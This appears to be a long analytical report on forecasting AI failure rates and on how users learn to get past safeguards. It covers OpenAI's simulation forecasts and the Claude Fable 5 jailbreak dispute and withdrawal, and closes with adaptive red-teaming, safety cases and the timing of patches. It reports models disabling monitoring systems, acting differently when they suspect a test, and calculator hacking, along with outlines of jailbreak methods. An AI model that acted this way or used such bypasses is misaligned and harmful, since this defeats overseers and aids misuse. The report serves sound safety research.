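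Users aren't the only source of the variation, because OpenAI also changed its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) during these periods. Some of the variation is probably chance. The GPT-5.1 sample contained about 200,000 conversations over four weeks, or 50,000 a week. A failure that occurs in ten of every 100,000 replies would appear about five times a week, and could easily appear three times one week and seven the next.

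The researchers sampled conversations from a long period so that their forecasts would cover a wide range of uses. They now think the most recent conversations might have worked better. These would be closer to the inputs the new model receives, but would still come from people using the previous model.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI has kept using the method, but its later documents add little evidence about whether the forecasts are accurate. When it published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it warned that traffic drifts over time and that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. By July, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare those forecasts with what happened.

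The GPT-5.6 card reports a more accurate simulation. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on conversations from GPT-5.5's own users, the median error for disallowed content was 1.2-fold, and much of the error looked like chance. This test excludes the effect of changed inputs, because the simulated and actual rates both came from GPT-5.5's traffic. If OpenAI keeps improving the simulation, changed inputs will account for a larger share of the remaining error.

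The company also now makes its predictions by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that flaws common to both tend to cancel out. Using this method, it forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with the main GPT-5.6 model, Sol. Both simulations use the same set of old conversations, so the comparison can't show how the new model's users will change their requests.

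For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also measured how often the models reasoned about being graded or monitored. The rate was higher than in its earlier measurement for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the conversations had changed.

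Coding tasks are harder to simulate than chat because the model acts on files and services whose state keeps changing. OpenAI has another model simulate their responses. In the earlier study, Williams and colleagues tested how realistic this was by showing a model a real and a simulated continuation of a task and asking it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, the project's code and records of past responses.

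The simulation was less convincing for Astra. A judge chose the simulated continuation 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original conversations, although those came from a mix of models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast will be too low even if users change nothing. This probably doesn't explain the difference between the two models, since Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness.

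### Old public chats in place of current traffic

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats from April 2023 to May 2024, could replace them. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams's team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations.

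Using WildChat conversations, which were about two years older and came from a different group of users, made the average error about 40% larger. That increase is surprisingly small given how much people's use of chatbots changed in those years. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would show a given failure less often 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

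Many failures depend more on the model's habits than on a particular kind of request. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion article that covers two more models, reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in actual use. The WildChat conversations took place more than a year before GPT-5.1 came out, so the users could not have learned anything about it, but their ordinary questions still revealed its habit.

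Forecasts for individual failures were much less accurate than the averages suggest. In the companion article, the correlation between WildChat forecasts and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. WildChat forecasts were weakest for failures involving tools and long tasks, because WildChat conversations are mostly short. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

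Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such failures as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight kinds of misbehavior they tracked, including these six. WildChat is probably worse for these failures, but how much worse is unclear.

Outside researchers also can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognize dishonesty. When Williams and colleagues withheld this reasoning from the grader, the average error for these failures on WildChat rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. So outsiders can use public data to make rough forecasts for everyday chat.

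The extra error from WildChat can't be attributed to the age of its data alone. WildChat's users chose a free service that published their conversations, and they differ from today's ChatGPT users in many other ways. People who intended serious misuse also had good reason to avoid the service.

### Why LENS reports a 73% loss

Seegmiller and Preum used the same public data and found that even moderate shifts in prompts went with "large performance drops (73% average loss)". Their conclusion appears much more alarming, but their method, LENS, measures something quite different from a failure rate.

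The researchers trained 81 small models by fine-tuning three existing ones on each of 27 sets of WildChat prompts and GPT responses. They then tested each model on prompts from a different period, user group or region, against a model of the same type whose training data came from the same source as the test prompts. For each of 192 combinations, both models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was more helpful. The model with the mismatched training data lost 73% of the comparisons.

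| Difference between training and test prompts | Combinations | Similarity of prompts | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

MAUVE, the similarity score, is close to 1 for two very similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

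A model's loss rate in this kind of comparison can be 100% even if all its answers are good, because the judge may slightly prefer the other model's answer every time. The judge, GPT-4o, compared answers on qualities such as relevance, accuracy and detail, but was not instructed to assess safety. Seegmiller and Preum also started from a version of WildChat with toxic conversations removed, so the test contained few of the requests that safeguards are meant to stop.

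Only the comparison over time involves newer prompts, and it found a modest effect. Models without the newer training data lost 44% of the comparisons, while two equally good models with the same number of ties would each have lost about 41%. The gap tended to widen as the training data got older. The prompts had changed considerably, with a similarity of 0.54, so a large change in what people write can have a small effect on how well a model serves them. OpenAI's results with WildChat suggest the same.

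The other two comparisons raise the average to 73%, but they test a model on different people from those it was trained on and don't follow anyone as they learn. One trains the model on, say, early and infrequent users and tests it on late and frequent ones. The other trains it on prompts from Tokyo and tests it on prompts from Paris. The comparison over time mixes newcomers with people who had changed their habits.

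The differences between groups may also be exaggerated. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high. One possible reason is that frequent users often sent many versions of the same template. If some versions were in the opponent's training data and others in the test, the opponent had already been trained on nearly the same prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates and kept the training and test prompts separate, but neither step would remove near copies.

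The researchers also read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts. The later prompts tended to be longer and to include explicit instructions about format, while the earlier ones were more casual. This fits the idea that people learn what a model can do. But the researchers chose the pairs to bring out the contrast, so the pairs don't show how common the change was.

### Determined users and other gaps

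Average failure rates are a poor measure of rare, determined misuse. Suppose a model gives 20 disallowed replies of some kind per 100,000, including 0.01 per 100,000 from one workaround that users use to get dangerous instructions. If the workaround becomes 50 times as common, it produces 0.5 replies per 100,000, and the total rises by 2.5% to about 20.5. That increase is far too small to notice when the median forecast is off by a factor of 1.5. In the earlier example of a spreading workaround, the failure rate rose 19-fold because the calculation counted only harmful requests.

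The simulation may miss very rare failures. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A rarer failure could still be the most important one if the model gave someone instructions for a serious attack. The company therefore describes simulation as an addition to red-teaming.

The researchers also left out many of the settings where people might adapt most. They excluded business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and the API, which lets outside software send requests to a model and so lets someone automatically try thousands of phrasings. The main study also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who want to hide what they are doing have a reason to choose temporary chats or refuse that permission.

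Simulating a single reply also misses how users change their next message in response to the new model. Suppose GPT-5.2 refused a pharmacist's question about overdoses, and she asked again, giving her clinical reason. A simulation that continues from her second message tests GPT-5.4 on wording she chose because GPT-5.2 refused. GPT-5.4 might have answered her first question, or refused both and led her to try a third wording that isn't in the old conversations. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. That may hold for averages over ordinary chat, where few conversations include a refusal, but not for people who keep trying after one.

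A forecast can closely match the rate measured after release and still be too low, because the same grader produces both figures. If users learn to disguise a request so well that the grader labels the harmful answer harmless, it will miss the failure both before and after release.

The forecasts for GPT-5.5 also covered only the model's own replies, without the other safeguards around it. OpenAI expected these safeguards to lower the actual rate of disallowed replies. But if users learned to get past a safety classifier, more harmful replies would reach them and the forecast rate for the model would stay the same.

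## What happened when Claude Fable 5's safeguards met outside users?

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 under a US government order three days after releasing it in June 2026. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic's main pre-release result, that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, still stood when the model returned on July 1. The dispute was mostly about which requests the safeguards should have blocked, and the order came too soon for ordinary users to have learned much.

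### A wide margin of blocked requests

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic, only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to a small group of organizations that defend important software, and released Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that Fable 5's classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier detects one of these, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified.

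After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block |
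| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, repairing known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and "dual use" means both attackers and defenders want the same help. Anthropic calls the blocked requests in the last two rows the safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

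Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and only those scoring 60 or more are dangerous. If it blocks at 60, a rewording that lowers the score by 10 points gets some dangerous requests through. If it blocks at 40, the same rewording gets only harmless requests through, and a user would have to lower the score by more than 20 points to get dangerous help. But the lower threshold also blocks harmless requests scoring between 40 and 60, which gives the people who send them a reason to learn to rephrase. It also makes bypasses look more common, because getting an answer to a harmless but blocked request counts as a bypass.

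At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This figure includes justified blocks and counts sessions rather than requests, so it is not a false positive rate. It is also an average across all users, and people who work in security or biology would have been blocked far more often.

One safeguard, at first invisible to users, limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported on June 10 that the company had apologized, decided to make the safeguard visible, and warned that users might see more false positives. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes Anthropic as saying that it can target invisible safeguards more narrowly. Users who can see when a safeguard acts can learn where its limits are, so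 the developer has to block more to get the same protection. Participants in the Kenyan experiment likewise found a rule easier to game once they could see it.

### What the testers had tried

Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding failures. Participants spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent single messages asking for help with planning a cyberattack, writing exploits or evading defenses. The partner also tried adding 30 public jailbreak techniques to these requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could go back and start again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than earlier models, and Anthropic had seen no jailbreak succeed on more realistic tasks.

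There were also signs that the safeguards could be broken. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. 0DIN, a company that sells jailbreak findings, tried older jailbreaks from its catalog on three Claude models. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which the company had only a few days to test. Anthropic wrote at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before people used them at scale.

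Testing before release also involves far fewer attempts than use afterwards. If a million people each spend one minute trying to get past a safeguard, that adds up to about 16,700 hours. Most are less skilled than a professional tester, but they try things a professional might not think of, and they can copy one another.

### Two bypass claims and an order

Soon after the launch on June 9, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator online made the first public claim of a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It also argued that Pliny had only got the model past its own refusals and that the separate classifiers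 had kept working.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) takes the opposite view, that users bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as the safeguard. Trained refusals are one layer, and they evidently failed. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the classifiers worked, because the evidence that they did is Anthropic's own review of the screenshots and recent usage.

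The second claim came from Amazon. Its researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

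Accounts differ on what prompted the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern, but identifies the Amazon report as the probable basis. Hall blames Pliny's post. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, both the report and the post alarmed officials, who reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, so could foreign adversaries.

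### Three readings of the Amazon report

Anthropic argued that the method gave nobody a new ability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the year before. Anthropic called the behavior a borderline case inside the safety margin, and argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop all developers from releasing new ones.

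Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denies that the researchers bypassed anything. She argues that the model did ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic couldn't remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could reproduce the results, and that Fable 5's safeguards were already so sensitive that security workers joked about them on launch day.

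Moussouris is well qualified to judge the report, and she said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen the report. The other signatories were judging it from descriptions.

The government never explained its reasoning in comparable detail, but there is a reasonable case for caution. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only the flaws and the demonstration in the report. It doesn't show what the same method could have gotten out of Fable 5 on harder targets, where the model has an advantage over the others. Researchers had also needed only three days, and a hostile government could assign more people for longer. If officials thought even a small chance of unlocking Mythos 5's full abilities was unacceptable, a few minor results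 might have been enough for them to act.

That argument supports a temporary halt better than it supports the choice of target. CyberScoop notes that the order didn't cover a comparable OpenAI product. Senator Mark Warner accepts that export limits on AI models may sometimes be necessary, but he questioned whether security concerns or hostility to Anthropic motivated this one. Willison also quotes an Axios report in which an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change in Anthropic's attitude might be enough to end the dispute.

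### What the repair did to both error rates

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the department that had issued the order, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center considered them "extraordinarily strong".

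The 99% figure applies to the method in the report, not to variations on it. Small changes in wording made some blocked jailbreaks from 2023 work again.

The repair also made the classifier flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted this, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that routine coding and debugging are what defenders do all day. She adds that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos 5, so they would have to use the weaker model whenever the classifier flagged a request.

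Later updates narrowed the margin again:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Blocked requests | Evidence on missed harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launched | Blocks in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak found |
| July 1 | Cybersecurity classifier retrained | More routine coding flagged | Reported method blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Biology classifier retrained | Biology blocks down about 85% | Classifier "still generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research |
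| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Cybersecurity blocks down about 60% per session | No critical-severity jailbreak found |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | All blocks down about 55% | Safeguards as robust as before, according to Anthropic |

The biology update shows how a developer can block fewer harmless requests without simply letting more harmful ones through. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. This helps the classifier distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, whereas raising the threshold for blocking only lets more of both through.

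The September figure is harder to interpret because Anthropic also changed which uses it allows. *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the drop to a decision to let people use the model to find software flaws, though not to write exploits. The announcement also applies the 60% to both false positives and all interventions, which are different quantities.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If the September and November figures are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks about 84% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5 did after its July repair. They may not be, because the September figure covers sessions in Anthropic's coding tool and the November figure covers early testing in three products. The users may also have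 changed, since some will have learned which wording avoids a block, and security professionals can now apply for access to Mythos, which would take their requests out of Fable's count. Running the same set of requests through both classifiers would remove these effects.

There is much less evidence on missed harmful requests. Anthropic has published no false negative rate for any of these versions. It first reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak, and later that they had found no critical-severity one. Critical is the top level of a scale described below, so the later statement would be true even if testers had found a jailbreak one level down. Two outside organizations tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated tests. But Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*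 that Anthropic left the UK institute out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1. In June, the institute had come closer to a universal jailbreak than any other outside tester.

Failures may also be harder to find after release. In June, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. From September, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retained, until a new system that stores the data under the customers' control was ready.

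### An out-of-date test or an unclear boundary?

There is little sign that the tests had gone out of date, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the order came, and nobody has shown that the Amazon method spread among ordinary users in that time. The researchers did adapt on a small scale by asking differently after Fable 5 refused their first request, but a tester could have asked the same way before launch. The tests had a gap from the start, because the partner's test used single messages asking for openly harmful help. Its perfect result therefore did not measure how often the safeguards would fail over several steps of work that looked defensive.

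Including such requests would not have settled the matter, because testers would also have had to decide what the right response was. Suppose a model receives 100 borderline requests, answers 30 and blocks 70. From these same results, a tester who considers the requests harmless will report a false positive rate of 70%, while one who considers them harmful will report a false negative rate of 30%.

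The categories Anthropic published after the order only partly resolve this. Under them, repairing known flaws is benign, finding flaws that other tools can find is low-risk, and the classifiers should block exploit writing. The Amazon results involved all three. By this standard, most of what Fable 5 did was acceptable or nearly so, but the exploit demonstration was arguably a real failure, even though much weaker models could have written the exploit.

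A request can also change from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model, because finding a flaw is high-risk only if other widely available models can't find it. By September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to do the kind of flaw-finding that had helped to get Fable 5 withdrawn in June. A test that used labels from June would now count some permitted answers as failures, so labels can become outdated even if users haven't learned anything.

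The main problem in this episode was therefore an unclear boundary, though the tests also had a gap. User adaptation became more important once Anthropic announced the repair, because anyone interested in the method then had a reason to look for variations. The published figures can't show how well the classifier has held up against them.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge the severity of a jailbreak, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one before. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

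- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the same method works on. A method that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models a person who has the method needs to turn it into an attack.
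- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the method. A public method gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

Assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level. They can raise that level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is 0, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0 without working out the other scores.

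The same jailbreak can therefore change in severity while the model stays the same. With invented scores, its history might look like this:

| Situation | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a trusted reporter knows the method | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| A few private groups share it | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Other tools partly catch up | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 or 5, depending on how far it has spread |
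| Other tools match it completely | 0 | – | – | – | CJS-0 |

The third row totals 5 with the method circulating in private groups, and would total 4 if only the reporter knew it. Sharing a jailbreak can also raise its ease score, because people who share one often refine it until it works on the first try.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's capability gain can fall over time. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a jailbreak with the same result would rate CJS-0 today. A developer that scores a jailbreak only once will miss any later rise or fall in its severity.

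The scale would probably not have ended the argument in June. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method provided no capability gain and would rate CJS-0. An official who suspected it could do more on harder targets would have rated it higher, and the scale doesn't specify who decides the rating. Adding the scores is also rough, since it treats a point of discoverability as equal to a point of capability gain.

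The Amazon method started out in a private report but became easy to find within days, and by June 16 news articles and blogs had described it. The publicity did no harm if the method really added no capability. If officials were right to fear that it added some, the publicity made it more dangerous, but Fable 5 was offline at the time, so Anthropic could retrain the classifier before anyone tried the method on the model again. A developer whose model stays online doesn't get that pause, so it is also worth testing how quickly the developer can respond.

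## How can a safety test allow for users who learn?

A developer can't test phrasings that nobody has thought of yet, but it can pay testers to adapt to the safeguards as users will, take new test prompts from recent use, measure how quickly it finds and fixes a workaround, and decide in advance when to test again. How quickly it responds can matter as much as the test result at release, because a workaround that keeps spreading does most of its damage later on.

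| Approach | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers who adapt | The effort needed to get past the safeguards | Skilled people's time | Ideas the testers don't have, and how many users will copy them |
| Tests refreshed from recent use | How often the system fails on what people now ask | Reading and grading private conversations | Harmful requests that are too rare or too well disguised to find |
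| Timed repairs | How long a new workaround stays usable | Staff on call, and more mistaken blocks after hasty fixes | Workarounds that nobody reports or detects |
| Set dates and events for retesting | Nothing directly, but they make the developer repeat the other tests | Repeating those tests | Changes between dates that don't set off a trigger |

### Testers who adapt to the safeguard

In a fixed test, every model gets the same requests. An adaptive tester reads the refusal, guesses what caused it and tries a different request, as a determined user would. Adaptive testers often get past defenses that hold up in fixed tests.

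Anthropic's classifiers for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons improved because of this kind of testing. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and a bug bounty found only one universal jailbreak. In further testing, Anthropic found two broad types of attack that could still work, partly because the classifiers judged requests and answers separately. A new classifier that reads both together more than halved the number of successful attempts by human testers, but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic then added a first check that uses little computing and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifiers. The final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

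Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, this result shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one per 570 hours. At that upper limit, a million users who each tried for one minute after release would find about 29. If the rate were a tenth of that because users are less skilled than testers, they would still find about three.

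The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. For questions about biological misuse, finding and applying a publicly known jailbreak took ten minutes on the earlier model. The later model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. However, the comparison covers only two models and one of the best-defended subjects. Safeguards improved much more slowly in other subjects and on some other recent models, and the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It also found almost no link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so a developer can't assume that a good result will carry over to a more capable successor.

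Testers also need to check whether a jailbroken model is still useful. Some of the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers lowered the model's score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. The UK institute's universal jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

### From testers' hours to risk

Seven hours is better than ten minutes, but the developer still has to decide whether it is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer could decide this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a model's help.

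Experts write a set of harmful requests that a malicious user would need answered. Testers try to get these requests answered despite the safeguards, in any order and wording, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). The results give a curve for each tester of requests answered against time spent. Account bans would constantly interrupt the testers, so the developer just tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time they would have lost, which a separate team measures.

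The next step turns this time into a cost for a real attacker. Let p₀(t) be the chance that an attacker succeeds after t days with the unprotected model, and p₁(t) the chance with safeguards. If he makes Q requests a day to the unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. If getting them past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days, then

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q).

The attacker has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it E(r) days later, and some attackers will have given up by then. The expected harm per year is

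risk = a × D × ∫ p₁(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model. (The printed formula for that risk uses p₀, apparently by mistake, which would make the safeguarded model seem to reduce risk.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt an attack and that none could succeed without the model. Each needs 120 answers and can use two a day, so the work takes 60 days. An attacker who gets all 120 answers has a 5% chance of success. If four of the ten would continue for 60 days, the expected number of successes without safeguards is 0.2 a year (10 × 0.4 × 0.05). If safeguards add half a day per answer, the work takes 120 days. Only one of the ten would continue that long, so the expected number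 falls to 0.05. A developer with a limit of 0.1 could release the model. But if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the extra time falls to almost nothing and the expected number returns to 0.2.

Clymer and colleagues therefore have the testers keep working after release, searching social media and buying jailbreaks on black markets as attackers might. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In an example simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to exceed the limit. The risk rises this slowly only if novices need a long time to turn answers into harm. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and it would be too long for an attack that takes only days.

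### Testing the daily patch

The imaginary developer also patches its safeguards every 24 hours. It collects jailbreaks that its classifiers detect, people post online or bounty hunters submit, and retrains both the model and the classifiers on them.

An ordinary red-team test would understate how useful this patching is. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the next patch, but a real novice could use only a few answers a day. So during the test, the developer patches after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

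If testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer has little to patch. The developer can then make several edited versions of each jailbreak and give them to different testers, who continue from those versions. This gives a steadier estimate of how well patching works against variations of a known method, but not of how well it works against a new method, or of how long the developer would take to notice a jailbreak that users kept to themselves.

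### Assumptions that learning users strain

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Choosing such values is difficult when users learn from one another.

The safety case requires testers who are more skilled, on average, than individual novices. A developer can probably hire such people, but it can't hire as many testers as there are users, and one user who finds a working method by luck can share it with everyone else. Testers who are allowed to search the internet can find published jailbreaks, but they may miss those shared only in private groups.

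The risk calculation also assumes a fixed number of independent attempts per year, and the simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try. But publicity can increase the number of attempts. Grok's image output rose fourteenfold within days of Musk's post, although people who would attempt mass harm are much rarer and may respond less to publicity. If news of the jailbreak doubled the attempts in the invented example from 10 to 20 a year, the risk would rise to 0.4.

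The safety case assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model. People who have learned what the model refuses may ask it only for what it will readily give and find the rest elsewhere. This could save them time that the testers treat as unavoidable in their curves.

Testers learn too. After months of repeated tests, they will already know the answers to many of the requests, so they can spot the model's mistakes more easily. This errs on the side of overstating the risk, but a rising success rate may then reflect more experienced testers rather than weaker safeguards.

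Developers are only beginning to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Those safety cases concern training runs, whereas one for a released model also has to predict what its users will discover.

### How much does a quick fix help?

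Imagine that 20 accounts know a workaround and that their number doubles every two days. After t days, 20 × 2^(t/2) accounts know it. If each account makes one harmful request a day until the developer fixes the problem, the totals are:

| Day of the fix | Accounts that know the workaround | Harmful requests answered by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | about 145 |
| 8 | 320 | about 720 |
| 12 | 1,280 | about 3,000 |
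| 14 | 2,560 | about 6,100 |

By day 14, the workaround has reached 32 times as many accounts as on day 4, and the model has answered about 42 times as many harmful requests. Half of those requests arrive in the last two days.

A developer with a worse test result can therefore end up with less misuse. Suppose one developer misses a single workaround before release and takes 14 days to fix it. Its model answers about 6,100 harmful requests. Another developer misses ten workarounds but fixes each on day 4, so its model answers about 1,450.

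An early fix also leaves fewer people looking for a replacement. If 5% of the accounts find a variation that still works, a fix on day 4 leaves four accounts with a working method, and a fix on day 14 leaves 128. At the same rate of growth, the four accounts would take ten days to grow to 128.

Growth like this can't last, since by day 60 the formula gives about 21 billion accounts, more than twice the number of people alive. Suppose that only 5,000 accounts would ever want the workaround, and that growth slows as fewer remain to be reached. About 79 accounts then know it on day 4 and 1,700 on day 14, so the early fix still makes a large difference. By day 20 the number is about 4,000, compared with 20,480 under unlimited doubling. After that, delaying the fix adds few new users, though the existing ones can keep using the workaround.

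The two-day doubling time is also invented. Most jailbreaks shared in 2023 spread much more slowly, but a workaround can reach thousands of people in a day if a popular account posts it. For the most dangerous requests, even a fix on day 4 may be too late, because one answer could be enough to cause harm.

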